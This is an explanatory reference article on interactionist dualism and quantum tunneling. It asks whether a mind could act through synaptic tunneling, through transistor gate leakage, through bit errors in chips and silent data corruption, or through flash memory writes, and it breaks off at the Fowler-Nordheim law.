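# Quantum tunneling in transistors, flash memory and hardware random number generators as sites of mental influence

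## What was proposed for the synapse, and what would the same thing need in a chip?

Interactionist dualism is the view that the mind is not physical and that it causes physical events. On this view, a decision to raise an arm is not a state of the brain, but it causes a change in the brain that would not otherwise have happened. René Descartes held a version of this view in the seventeenth century. Its best-known scientific defender in the twentieth was John Eccles, a neurophysiologist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the synapse, the junction at which one nerve cell passes a signal to the next. Anyone who holds the view has to explain where the mind acts on the physical world. A site of mental influence is a physical event through which a nonphysical mind could change what a brain or machine does. Eccles looked for such sites among quantum events because quantum mechanics does not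 determine the outcome of any single one.

Computer chips contain quantum events too. Electrons leak through the insulation inside transistors, flash memory stores data by pushing electrons through a barrier, and hardware random number generators turn physical noise into bits. If a mind can influence a synapse through a quantum event, the idea alone doesn't rule out the same influence in a chip. Whether it applies to chips depends on what the synaptic proposal needs in order to work.

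### The gap that quantum mechanics seems to leave

The standard objection to interactionist dualism is causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect is either determined by physical causes or has its chances fixed by them. Classical physics implied the stricter version, in which physical causes determine every effect. Stapp (2006) explains in *Quantum Interactive Dualism* that under the classical laws, the state of every particle and field at one moment fixes their state at all later moments. A mind that made any difference would have to break those laws.

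*The Eccles-Beck Approach*, a short commentary written from the standpoint of Stapp's theory, reports two reasons Eccles gave for believing that mind and brain interact. The first is that classical physics does not entail that feelings exist. The second is that if feelings had no effects, evolution could not have matched them to behavior, yet they clearly do match. Georgiev, in *The Causal Consciousness*, supports the second reason with William James's argument that if pain had no effects, burning a hand might as well feel pleasant. This is a good argument against epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces the mind but the mind has no effects. It does not refute physicalists, who say that pain is a brain state and so has all the effects of that state.

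Quantum mechanics loosened the stricter half of causal closure. The theory describes a system by a state that assigns a number, an amplitude, to each possible outcome of a measurement. The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities: the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. If the squared amplitude for "the particle gets through" is 0.25, then about a quarter of a long run of identical trials will end that way. On the standard reading, nothing in the theory or in the world before the trial determines which ones. A coin toss is different, since someone who knew enough about the throw could predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* makes the contrast in these terms, and adds the qualification that matters most for dualists: single quantum events are undetermined, but statistical laws govern them in bulk. (Some interpretations,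 such as David Bohm's, restore determinism underneath. A dualist who relies on the gap has to reject them.)

The gap is therefore narrow, because physics fixes the odds and leaves only the single outcome open. The encyclopedia also notes a problem for dualists who rely on this gap. Randomness is no easier to reconcile with the will than determinism is, since an arm that rises by chance does not rise because someone willed it.

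### Tunneling

The quantum event in Eccles's proposal, and in much of a chip, is tunneling: the passage of a particle through a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross in classical physics. A ball without the energy to clear a hill rolls back every time. The wave that describes a quantum particle does not stop at the edge of the barrier; it dies away inside, and if the barrier is thin, a little of the wave survives on the far side. The particle then has some chance of turning up there. For a flat barrier that is not too thin, the chance per attempt is roughly

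T ≈ exp(−2κd), where κ = √(2m(V − E))/ħ.

T is the probability that the particle gets through the barrier, and d is the barrier's thickness. The particle has mass m and energy E, the barrier has height V (also an energy), and V − E is the energy the particle lacks to go over the barrier. The constant ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The quantity κ is the rate at which the wave decays with distance.

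Barrier thickness, particle mass and energy shortfall all appear in an exponent, so small changes in them have large effects on the chance of tunneling. For an electron one electronvolt short of the energy needed to clear the barrier, κ is about 5.1 per nanometer. (An electronvolt, eV, is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt.) The electron gets through a barrier one nanometer thick about once in 28,000 attempts, and through one two nanometers thick about once in 800 million. A hydrogen atom weighs about 1,840 times as much as an electron, which multiplies κ by 43 and reduces the chance of crossing the one-nanometer barrier to around 10⁻¹⁹¹. Electrons can therefore tunnel over nanometers, but atoms hardly tunnel at all except through very low barriers or over distances much smaller than the spacing between atoms.

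### Beck and Eccles, step by step

Eccles found a physicist, Friedrich Beck, to work out the details. Beck and Eccles (1992), in *Quantum aspects of brain activity and the role of consciousness*, start from ordinary neuroscience. When a nerve impulse reaches the terminal, the end of a nerve fiber, calcium ions flow in. A vesicle, a small bag of transmitter molecules, fuses with the cell membrane and empties into the gap between the cells, where the transmitter acts on the next neuron. This release is called exocytosis. *Exocytosis and Synaptic Vesicle Function* summarizes the standard account, in which a protein called synaptotagmin responds to the calcium and the SNARE proteins bring the two membranes together.

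An impulse that reaches a synapse often fails to trigger exocytosis, the release of transmitter from a vesicle. In his restatement of the model, Georgiev cites recordings from the hippocampus in which an impulse released transmitter with a probability between 0.16 and 0.30. The terminal holds about 40 vesicles in a regular grid, and an impulse empties at most one of them. Beck and Eccles wanted to know what determines whether an impulse releases transmitter.

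Physiologists call transmitter release "quantal" because transmitter is released in packets, each called a quantum. The abstract of the 1992 paper moves from that word to a quantum mechanical model in a single sentence. Bernard Katz, in his Nobel lecture (1970), set out the evidence that nerve endings store transmitter in vesicles and that these open into the gap. Each vesicle holds about 10,000 molecules, according to UTHealth's *Role of Calcium in Transmitter Release*. A purely classical process could also release packets with a probability below 1, and *The Eccles-Beck Approach* concedes that classical models of this exist, so the claim that release depends on quantum mechanics needs a separate argument.

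Beck supplied a mechanism. The arriving impulse lifts some electronic configuration in the terminal into a metastable state, one that will last for a while but not forever. A barrier separates this state from the one that sets off exocytosis. If a particle tunnels through the barrier, the vesicle opens. If the state decays first, nothing happens. Georgiev gives the rate as

k ≈ ω₀ exp(−2∫√(2M[V(q) − E₀]) dq/ħ),

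where M is the particle's mass, E₀ its energy, V(q) the height of the barrier at position q, and ω₀ = E₀/ħ the number of attempts per second. With a flat barrier the exponential becomes the exp(−2κd) of the simpler formula. At an energy of 0.01 eV the particle makes about 1.5 × 10¹³ attempts per second. The "particle" is a quasiparticle, a collective motion of many constituents that obeys the equations of a single one.

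The model yields release probabilities from 0 to 0.7. The encyclopedia counts this as agreement with observation, but it is not strong support, because nobody had measured the barrier. Since the barrier could be set to give almost any answer, the model was bound to cover the range that experimenters had found.

Heat could also open vesicles, because a warm molecule sometimes picks up enough energy from its surroundings to go over a barrier without tunneling. If that is what happens, quantum mechanics has little to do with it. Beck and Eccles addressed this by comparing energies. By the uncertainty principle, a particle of mass M confined to a distance Δq has a kinetic energy E₀ ≈ h²/(2MΔq²), where h is Planck's constant. Heat gives it E_th ≈ 0.013 eV at room temperature. Quantum effects dominate when E₀ exceeds E_th, which is more likely for light particles confined to short distances.

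Published values for the resulting mass limit differ by a factor of about a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the energy threshold at 10⁻² eV and says that, over several nanometers, the particle must weigh less than 10 electrons. *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023), a review, gives the limit as six hydrogen atoms. Both are right if they assume different distances, because the formula gives about six hydrogen masses for a distance (Δq) of 0.1 nanometers and about 13 electron masses for 3 nanometers. Whether a particle is light enough therefore depends almost entirely on how far it has to go. Georgiev reports that Beck and Eccles arrived at a quasiparticle with the mass of a hydrogen atom, which is below the limit at 0.1 nanometers but far above it at 3.

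In the model, the tunneling step takes at most about 10⁻¹² seconds, while the cell's own processes take 10⁻⁹ seconds or longer. The trigger has therefore fired or failed before the rest of the cell has changed, so Beck could treat the two separately.

Georgiev also prefers tunneling because heat is uncontrolled, whereas the cell can tune a tunneling rate by adjusting the barrier. But a cell could tune a thermal rate the same way, since that rate also depends exponentially on the barrier's height and a mammal's brain stays at nearly the same temperature all day. The real advantage of tunneling for the dualist is that no earlier physical state determines its outcome.

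In this proposal, an intention acts by "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis in selected cortical areas". It makes many terminals at once slightly more likely to respond to an impulse they have already received, without pushing a vesicle or adding a signal of its own.

The effect of an intention would depend on how many synapses it influenced. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 terminals receive an impulse, each with a release probability of 0.25. On average 250 release transmitter, give or take about 14. If an intention raises the probability at one terminal, the total hardly changes. If it raises the probability at all of them to 0.26, the average becomes 260, which is still within the usual scatter. At 0.30 the average becomes 300, and the neurons downstream receive a signal that chance would seldom produce. An intention would therefore have to change the release probabilities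 noticeably at many of the right synapses at once. Whether physics permits such a departure from the Born rule is a separate question.

Beck and Eccles do not explain how a mind would do any of this. In *The effect of silent thinking on the cerebral cortex*, Eccles borrowed from the physicist Henry Margenau the idea that mind resembles a quantum probability field, with neither mass nor energy, that acts at "microsites". He also divided the mind into units called psychons and assigned each to a dendron, a bundle of cortical tissue with many synapses. The comparison to a field does not supply a mechanism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia observes that Beck and Eccles give no further justification for the claim that volition raises the probability. It also quotes Beck, after Eccles's death, as writing that science "cannot, by its very nature" answer questions about the mind.

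Researchers have pursued the physical half of the proposal for longer than the mental half. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, recast the trigger as an electron transfer in the synaptic membrane. Georgiev and James Glazebrook later replaced the unnamed quasiparticle with a Davydov soliton, a packet of vibration that travels along a protein and would twist the SNARE proteins. A 2025 preprint, *Quantum Tunneling–Gated Vesicle Fusion*, models vesicle fusion with a tunneling step to explain why some releases come so late. *Quantum biology* (2026), a review, says that tunneling can affect transmitter release. If all of this is correct, tunneling would be one step in how synapses work, as it is in some enzymes, but the question of whether anything nonphysical influences it would be no closer to an answer than it was in 1992.

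### Stapp's alternative, and the trouble with warm tissue

Henry Stapp, a physicist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wanted the mind to have effects without changing any odds. He started from John von Neumann's account of measurement, in which someone puts a yes-or-no question to a physical system (von Neumann's Process 1) and nature answers with the probabilities given by the Born rule. No known law fixes which question is asked or when, so Stapp gave that choice to the mind. His proposal relies on the quantum Zeno effect. Over a short interval, the chance that a system drifts out of its present state grows with the square of the interval, so asking the question ten times in that interval instead of once cuts the total chance of drifting to about a tenth. Stapp proposed that mental effort makes the questions come faster, which keeps a pattern of brain activity that encodes an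 action, his "template for action", in place long enough for the action to follow. The odds of each answer stay the same, a difference that *The Eccles-Beck Approach* emphasizes. But the proposal needs the extra assumption that effort speeds up the questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody has worked out how the required superpositions and collapses would occur in assemblies of neurons.

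Physicists dispute whether quantum effects of the right sort survive in a warm, wet brain. Surrounding molecules constantly disturb any quantum state, destroying the interference between its alternatives, a process called decoherence. The best-known exchange concerns microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons that Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff connected with consciousness. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that superpositions there last less than 10⁻¹² seconds. Scott Hagan and colleagues revised his model in 2002 and got 10 to 100 microseconds, at least ten million times longer. Decoherence is less of a problem for Beck's trigger, which needs only about 10⁻¹² seconds. A proposal like Stapp's, which must hold a pattern across whole assemblies of neurons, looks more vulnerable. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* replies that decoherence removes the interference but does not pick an outcome, so something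 must still select one. That is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't show that a mind makes the selection.

### From one event to an act

Most quantum events have no noticeable effect. An atom in a rock can decay, for example, without visibly changing the rock. A quantum event can affect behavior only if something amplifies it, which physicists recognized within a few years of developing quantum mechanics.

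In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the astronomer Arthur Eddington asked whether a thought could depend on a quantum jump in a single atom of the brain. He concluded that it could not, given the heat and the constant collisions, and that a mind would have to act on large groups of atoms by altering the odds for all of them. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Arthur Compton was more willing to accept that a single event could matter. In his 1930s writings on free will, which include *The Freedom of Man* (1935), he described an apparatus in which a photon can go one of two ways. A photocell registers the photon's path and an amplifier sets off a stick of dynamite or does not, so the explosion is as unpredictable as the path.

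Beck and Eccles used both Compton's idea and Eddington's, whether or not they had either man in mind. The synapse is a Compton amplifier, since one tunneling event would release some 10,000 molecules, but its effect is far weaker than a stick of dynamite. At the junction between nerve and muscle, according to UTHealth, one vesicle has an effect of about half a millivolt, and 100 released together could produce 50 millivolts. The proposal therefore needs altered odds across many synapses, which is Eddington's idea.

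Others looked for the amplification elsewhere. *Quantum fluctuations and the action of the mind* calculates that a change within the limits of the uncertainty principle, magnified by a single collision, could align the directions of moving molecules, and that about 80 aligned molecules could break a chemical bond. It suggests that they could also open the sodium channels that start a nerve impulse. In *Searle's "Dualism Revisited"* (2008), Stapp argues that tiny differences at the nerve terminals grow through the butterfly effect until the state of the whole brain is uncertain.

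The butterfly effect is the weakest of these for the dualist's purpose. A chaotic system amplifies quantum events along with every other small disturbance, including thermal ones, and the result depends on all of them. A mind could change the outcome by nudging one ion, but to get the outcome it wanted, it would have to know what every other ion was about to do.

### Four conditions for a site

The synaptic proposal, with its difficulties, implies a list of what any site of mental influence must offer. The list is this reference's own; Beck and Eccles do not state it. A site qualifies only if:

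- physics leaves the event open;
- one event changes behavior;
- nothing later corrects it;
- the mind could match it to what it wants.

The proposal for the synapse relies on Beck's tunneling step to leave the outcome undetermined. If heat carries the vesicle over its barrier instead, this is much less clear, since the outcome may seem random only because we don't know the details of a great many collisions. A chip would likewise need an event whose outcome the circuit's design and voltages don't already settle. Tunneling alone is not enough, because when billions of electrons tunnel, the current is steady even though each electron may be unpredictable.

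Beck and Eccles's proposal is weak on the requirement that one event change behavior, because the release of one vesicle rarely decides anything. They get around this by proposing that the mind biases many events at once. The same might be possible in a chip, but biasing many events makes the matching harder, because a mind that works through a thousand events has to pick the right thousand. A single event that decides an output by itself would be a much better site than anything they found in the cortex.

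The brain corrects many errors without our noticing. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* grants that brains run many processes in parallel with considerable redundancy, so many combinations of synapses releasing transmitter or staying silent may lead to the same experience. Engineers also build error correction into chips. A logic gate treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and its noise margin is how far a voltage can stray before the gate misreads the bit. A quantum event that shifts the voltage by less than this margin does not change the gate's output. Memory chips also use codes that detect and correct wrong bits.

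The literature has done least to meet the matching condition. To raise an arm, a mind would have to favor release at the synapses that help to raise it and leave alone the ones that lower it. Eccles assigned each psychon, his unit of mind, to its own patch of cortex, but did not explain how the matching occurs. Georgiev argues that since only about a quarter of terminals respond to an impulse, something must select which ones, and that consciousness does this. But random release could produce the same proportion. The problem is more acute in a chip, because the meaning of a bit depends on the software that is running. The same memory cell may hold part of a photograph in the morning and part of a bank balance in the afternoon, with no difference in its electrons.

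A mind could act at a site that met all four conditions, but experiments would have to determine whether any mind does.

### Whose mind?

The question of whether a mind could act on a computer combines two questions. One is whether an outside mind, such as a user's, could act on a chip. The other is whether a machine could have a mind of its own that acts through its chips.

Eccles's theory does not supply the connection a user's mind would need to influence a processor across the desk. His psychons belong to particular dendrons in a particular brain, and he had no need to suppose that they could reach anything else. The user's mind would also be much less well matched to the processor than a psychon is to its dendron, since the user does not know what each transistor does. The hypothesis that users influence processors is testable, however, because users have minds and can say what outcome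 they want, and an experimenter can count the resulting bits.

A machine's own mind would be closer to what Eccles described, which was a mind joined to one physical system and acting through that system's quantum events. Its connection to the hardware would be strange, but no stranger than that of a psychon to a dendron. But the hypothesis assumes that the machine has a mind, which is a separate dispute, and it is far harder to test. Stapp described a similar problem. He allowed that his theory, taken as a description of reality, would have to admit agents other than human beings, but added that it would be virtually impossible to find out by experiment whether a large system in close contact with its surroundings was one of them.

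Whether people can shift the output of a random number generator by wishing is a separate question from whether a machine's mind could affect its own circuits. If people fail, that is evidence that their minds can't act outside their own skulls, but a machine's mind might still act inside its circuits. If people succeed, it doesn't follow that the machine has a mind.

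## Could a mind act through the current that leaks through a transistor's gate?

Electrons constantly tunnel through the thin insulation inside a processor's transistors. These events are open in the same way as the trigger Beck proposed for the synapse, and they are far more numerous, since a processor has billions of transistors. Whether they could carry a mind's influence depends on how much charge they move and how the rest of the circuit responds.

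### How a transistor switches, and why it leaks

A field-effect transistor, the kind in processors, is a switch. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) explains how it works. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns on or off a current between two others, the source and the drain. In an n-type transistor, the source and drain are silicon with added atoms that supply free electrons. The channel between them has few free electrons, so almost no current flows. A thin layer of insulation, traditionally silicon dioxide, separates the channel from the gate above it. A positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into the channel, where they form a conducting path. In a p-type transistor, a positive voltage turns the current off instead.

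The gate controls the channel with its electric field alone, and ideally no current crosses the insulation between them. But thinner insulation lets the same voltage draw more charge into the channel, so manufacturers thinned it from about 100 nanometers to 1.2, about five atoms thick. At that thickness, some electrons tunnel through.

Green, Gusev and colleagues (2001) report in *Ultrathin (<4 nm) SiO2 and Si–O–N gate dielectric layers for silicon microelectronics* that direct tunneling dominates the leakage once the oxide is thinner than about 3 nanometers. In experimental transistors, the measured current rose tenfold for every 0.2 nanometers of thinning, which is nearly what the tunneling formula predicts. Timp, Bude and colleagues (2000), in *The relentless march of the MOSFET gate oxide thickness to zero*, used a barrier of 3.15 eV and an effective electron mass half that of a free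 electron. With those values, the formula makes a crossing about 13 times as likely when the oxide is 0.2 nanometers thinner, or about 9 times when 1.5 volts across the oxide lowers the barrier's average height. Their own, fuller calculation matched the currents they measured in oxides 1.3 to 3.1 nanometers thick, with thickness as the only adjustable quantity. The evidence for tunneling is therefore much better here than at the synapse, where nobody has measured the barrier.

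Published leakage figures still vary a good deal. The table includes a calculated value from The Electrochemical Society Interface (2005) and two rounded values from the trade magazine Compound Semiconductor.

| Oxide thickness (nm) | Leakage (A/cm²) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | Green and colleagues |
| 1.2 | 100 (calculated) | The Electrochemical Society Interface |
| 1.3 | 1 | Green and colleagues |
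| 1.5 | about 10 | Compound Semiconductor |
| 1.6 | under 0.5 | Timp and colleagues |
| 1.9 | 0.001 | Green and colleagues |
| 3.0 | about 0.000001 | Compound Semiconductor |

Part of the disagreement is probably because the thickness is hard to measure. Timp and colleagues measured one oxide as 1.1 nanometers thick using reflected light, but an electron microscope showed oxygen spread over 1.6 nanometers. At a tenfold change in current per 0.2 nanometers, the 0.5-nanometer difference corresponds to a factor of about 300.

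Engineers worried about this current mainly because it wasted power. In *Analysis of Leakage Currents and Impact on Off-State Power Consumption*, Henson, Yong and colleagues (2000) estimated that fast logic could tolerate oxides as thin as 1.4 to 1.5 nanometers. Low-power chips and memory needed 1.8 to 2.0 nanometers. Memory needed the thicker oxide partly because leakage drains its stored charge. *1.5 nm direct-tunneling gate oxide Si MOSFET's* reports that transistors with a 1.5-nanometer oxide still operated normally while electrons tunneled through it.

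Chipmakers eventually reduced the leakage by using a thicker insulator made of a different material. An insulator's dielectric constant, k, measures how strongly the charges inside it respond to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. A material with three times that value can be three times as thick and still let the gate draw the same charge into the channel. Engineers express this as an equivalent oxide thickness, the real thickness multiplied by 3.9/k. In 2007 Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based "high-k" insulator and metal gates. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* reports that gate leakage fell more than 25-fold for n-type transistors and more than 1,000-fold for p-type. The extra thickness alone would have reduced leakage further, but hafnium compounds present a lower barrier to electrons than silicon dioxide does.

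The equivalent thickness has stayed near one nanometer since then. The newest processors wrap the gate around thin sheets of silicon to control the channel better, but they still use hafnium-based insulation, and some electrons still tunnel through it.

Electrons tunnel in other parts of a transistor too. Where the drain meets the silicon beneath it, a strong field lets electrons tunnel from a filled energy band to an empty one (band-to-band tunneling). In a channel only a few nanometers long, electrons can also tunnel straight from source to drain. Another leak, the subthreshold current, flows between source and drain when the transistor is off, and is mostly electrons with enough heat energy to go over the barrier. In a 2005 announcement of a manufacturing process, Intel named subthreshold, junction and gate-oxide leakage as the three major kinds. Each is a small current made up of many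 separate crossings, so the arithmetic for the gate also applies to the others.

### Seven electrons against six thousand

In 2004 Intel described transistors with a gate 35 nanometers long and an oxide 1.2 nanometers thick. Suppose such a gate is 100 nanometers wide and leaks 100 A/cm², which is at the high end of the published figures. Its area is 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ cm², so the current is 3.5 billionths of an ampere. About 7 electrons would cross the oxide in each clock cycle of a 3 GHz processor, which lasts a third of a nanosecond. Green and colleagues' measurements imply a lower rate of about one electron every four cycles.

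The gate is part of a node, which is a wire and everything connected to it. The node's voltage represents a bit. A reasonable round figure for its capacitance is 1 femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads). At 1 volt, a node of that capacitance holds about 6,000 electrons' worth of charge, so one electron changes its voltage by 0.16 millivolts. Moving the voltage halfway from 1 to 0 takes about 3,000 electrons.

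If the electrons cross independently, at an average of 7 per cycle, the chance that exactly n cross in a given cycle is

P(n) = e⁻⁷ 7ⁿ/n!

The number usually falls between 4 and 10. For n = 3,000, the formula gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰. Ten billion such transistors running at 3 GHz since the Big Bang would have had only about 10³⁷ chances for this to happen.

Physics therefore leaves open whether any given electron crosses, but the total number that cross hardly varies. About 21 billion electrons leak through this gate in one second, and the count typically differs from its average by about 145,000, less than a thousandth of one percent. The relative variation within a single cycle is much larger, but it is only two or three electrons on a node that holds thousands.

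A mind that could change the odds would still have little effect. If it made every electron 100 times as likely to tunnel, an enormous departure from the Born rule, about 700 would cross in a cycle and the voltage would shift by 0.11 volts. Even that shift assumes that nothing replaces the lost charge, whereas in an ordinary logic circuit a switched-on transistor replaces it by connecting the node to the power supply or to ground. The n-type transistor that Timp and colleagues measured carried 0.73 milliamperes per micrometer of width when fully on, which is about 150,000 electrons per cycle at a width of 100 nanometers.

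### How logic and memory undo small errors

The simplest logic gate is the inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. It has a p-type transistor between its output and the power supply and an n-type transistor between its output and ground, and the same input voltage goes to the gates of both transistors. A low input turns on the p-type transistor, which pulls the output up to the supply voltage. A high input turns on the n-type transistor, which pulls the output down to ground.

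Suppose an inverter runs on a 1-volt supply, and its output stays close to 1 volt for any input below 0.3 volts and close to 0 for any input above 0.7. The noise margin is then 0.3 volts, or about 1,900 electrons on a 1-femtofarad node. If a disturbance raises the input to 0.1 volts, the inverter still sends nearly a full volt to the next gate. Engineers call this restoring logic because every gate returns the voltage to its proper level, so a signal can pass through thousands of gates without small errors building up.

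This is the opposite of the butterfly effect that Stapp relied on for the brain. A logic gate shrinks small differences unless its input is near the middle of its range, where a slight change in the input produces a large change in the output. A signal crosses that region quickly when it switches, and the clock normally leaves enough time for it to settle before the next stage stores the result. An electron that tunnels during this crossing can shift the switching time very slightly but usually leaves the stored bit unchanged.

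Memory also restores its bits. Static memory, the kind inside a processor, stores each bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which holds the other's output steady. Dynamic memory, the kind used for a computer's main memory, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. That charge leaks away, so the chip reads and rewrites every cell many times a second.

Error-correcting codes deal with bits that flip anyway. The American mathematician Richard Hamming devised a simple one that stores four data bits in seven positions. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and each makes the number of 1s in its own group even:

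- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Since 2 and 4 add up to 6, the circuit flips the bit in position 6 back. Server memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which corrects any single error and detects any double error. A mind would have to flip at least four bits together to change one valid word into another without being detected.

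AI training shows that chips can produce identical results even though different electrons tunnel at different moments in each one. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, finds faulty GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI training. Engineers run the same training steps on two groups of GPUs and compare the results. The results ordinarily differ a little because computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. When the software fixes that order and the starting point of its random numbers, healthy GPUs produce results that match bit for bit.

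### When a single event flips a bit

Tunneling through an undamaged gate is too weak to flip a bit, but a particle from outside the transistor can flip one. Cosmic rays produce neutrons that displace silicon atoms, and traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging give off alpha particles. A particle frees roughly one electron for every 3.6 eV it deposits in silicon, so one that deposits a million electronvolts frees about 280,000. If enough of these electrons reach one node, they overwhelm its noise margin.

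An alpha particle leaves its nucleus by tunneling, and quantum mechanics does not determine when. One undetermined event can therefore flip a bit, making the chip an amplifier of the sort Compton described. A mind could use this only by choosing an atom that would decay at the right moment and send its particle toward the right cell. It could not move the atom, and error-correcting code in protected memory would usually correct the flipped bit.

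Such flips are uncommon. Meta (2025) reports that the industry had reduced them to about one fault per million devices. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) also says transient faults are comparatively rare on Earth, but that radiation could matter more if companies build data centers in space.

Memory cells that manufacturing variation or age has left barely able to hold a bit are a more promising site. An electron that tunnels into a defect in the gate insulation and stays there shifts the voltage at which the transistor turns on. For the gate in the worked example, the shift is about 1.6 millivolts, ten times the effect of one electron on the node. If a cell is within 1.6 millivolts of failing, one such electron could decide its bit. But heat also makes the voltage fluctuate by a few millivolts, and the mind would have to find such a cell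 at a moment when its bit mattered. Chipmakers also test for weak cells and leave extra margin so that few reach customers.

Tunneling can also damage a transistor permanently. Green and colleagues explain that electrons passing through the oxide can create defects, and the insulation fails once enough of these accumulate. One last electron might complete the damage, but the result would be a broken transistor.

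### Silent data corruption

A chip sometimes produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's *Silent Data Corruption* gives the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3. Error-correcting memory does not catch this, because the number was already wrong when it reached the memory. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study, notes that error-correcting codes protect on-chip memory and parity checks protect networks, but some other parts of the hardware have neither.

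Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, a thousand times its figure for particle strikes. Electronic Design's *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors* cites Alibaba's figure of 361 defective parts per million, or about one in 2,800. For AI training, Zheng and colleagues cite Meta, which reported a hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs and traced about 1.4 percent of failures to silent corruption, which works out to one case every eight days. They also cite Google, which saw a case every one to two weeks in clusters of its own AI chips.

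*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most silent data corruption in large-scale training to latent hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long stress. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Engineers had caught a quarter of the faults before deployment, while 40 percent appeared only after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually got worse. The vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress that gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

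Some of these errors are almost perfectly repeatable. When the ByteDance team reran the computations that had raised an alarm, one faulty GPU might fail every time and another once in a hundred million tries. A chip that always gives the same wrong answer to the same input leaves nothing open for a mind to decide. The rare, irregular failures are better candidates for mental influence because noise may cause them, but nobody has shown that the noise is a single quantum event.

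### Damage or purpose?

The known effects of these faults look like damage. In one ByteDance case, a GPU miscounted items while preparing a calculation, which left two tables mismatched in size and crashed the program. In another, engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same saved state. Four runs went normally, but in the other six the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, jumped suddenly at different steps. Meta describes errors that turn a value into "not a number", a marker for an invalid result, which then spreads through later calculations until the whole cluster stops.

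The way computers store numbers helps explain this. Many random bit flips change a number either too little to matter or enough to ruin the calculation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, and flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Training also absorbs many errors. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1 or 10 percent, the loss at first differed by less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some injected errors fade while others leave lasting damage, and that the errors with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful. To influence the finished model on purpose, the mind would need to know which changes would last and how each would alter the model.

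Influencing a model's answers after training would be more direct. Meta warns that silent errors can affect recommendations and language models' output, and a small error could pass unnoticed. But a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) may perform about 200 billion arithmetic operations per word it writes. To replace one sensible word with another, a mind would need to find an operation that favored the word it wanted and change its result by about the right amount.

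People can exploit hardware faults if they know where to cause them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows flip, and attackers have used this to take control of computers. They succeed because they know or can discover how the memory is laid out, and they can try repeatedly until the right bit flips. A person can't learn that layout just by wanting a computer to give a certain answer. A machine's own mind would be closer to the circuits, but it would still need to know what each bit represented in the program.

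The recorded faults vary with the hardware's age, the type of circuit and the numbers it is processing. None of these studies tested whether the errors also tended to match what anyone wanted, so they cannot exclude a small effect of this kind. But a mind that relied on faulty chips would keep losing them, because operators look for GPUs that give wrong answers and take them out of service.

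## Could a mind act through the tunneling that writes flash memory?

A single tunneling electron is more likely to matter in flash memory than in a transistor's gate. Flash memory, used in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives, writes data by tunneling. The electrons that cross can stay in place for years, and in some cells a few dozen of them separate one stored value from the next. In a processor, tunneling is a leak, and the surrounding circuits undo the effect of a stray electron.

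### How a flash cell stores a value

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer between its gate and its channel. In the older design, this layer is a floating gate, a piece of silicon surrounded by insulation. The insulation beneath it is 7 to 8 nanometers thick, according to Miccoli's *Investigation of the emerging physical mechanisms limiting the reliability of nanoscale Flash* (2012), a thesis based on work with the memory maker Micron. This insulation is about six times as thick as the leaky gate oxide in the 2004 processors. Many newer chips instead use a charge trap, a film of silicon nitride whose defects hold electrons in place.

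Electrons in the extra layer repel the electrons that would form the channel. This raises the cell's threshold voltage, which is the control gate voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct. To read a cell, the chip applies a known voltage to the control gate and senses whether current flows.

A cell that stores one bit needs two ranges of threshold voltage, one for 0 and one for 1. *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (Cai, Ghose and colleagues, 2017) calls these ranges voltage windows. Storing two bits takes four windows, three bits eight, and four bits sixteen. The windows must fit within the same total range, so each added bit halves their width.

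*Threshold Logic in a Flash* (2019) describes how a chip writes a cell. The chip grounds the silicon beneath the cell and puts 10 to 20 volts on the control gate, which makes electrons tunnel into the floating gate. A high voltage in the other direction pulls them out and erases the cell. Chips write many cells at a time and erase them in large blocks.

### The Fowler–Nordheim law

Electrons would hardly ever cross 7 or 8 nanometers of oxide if the barrier were equally high all the way through. The writing voltage tilts the barrier into a triangle about 3.2 eV high where the electron enters. In a field of 10 million volts per centimeter (10 MV/cm), or one volt per nanometer, the barrier falls by 1 eV per nanometer. After 3.2 nanometers, the electron has enough energy to cross the rest of the oxide without tunneling. Fowler–Nordheim tunneling is tunneling through an insulator whose barrier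 a strong electric field has thinned in this way.

The current follows the law

J = A·E²·exp(−B/E),

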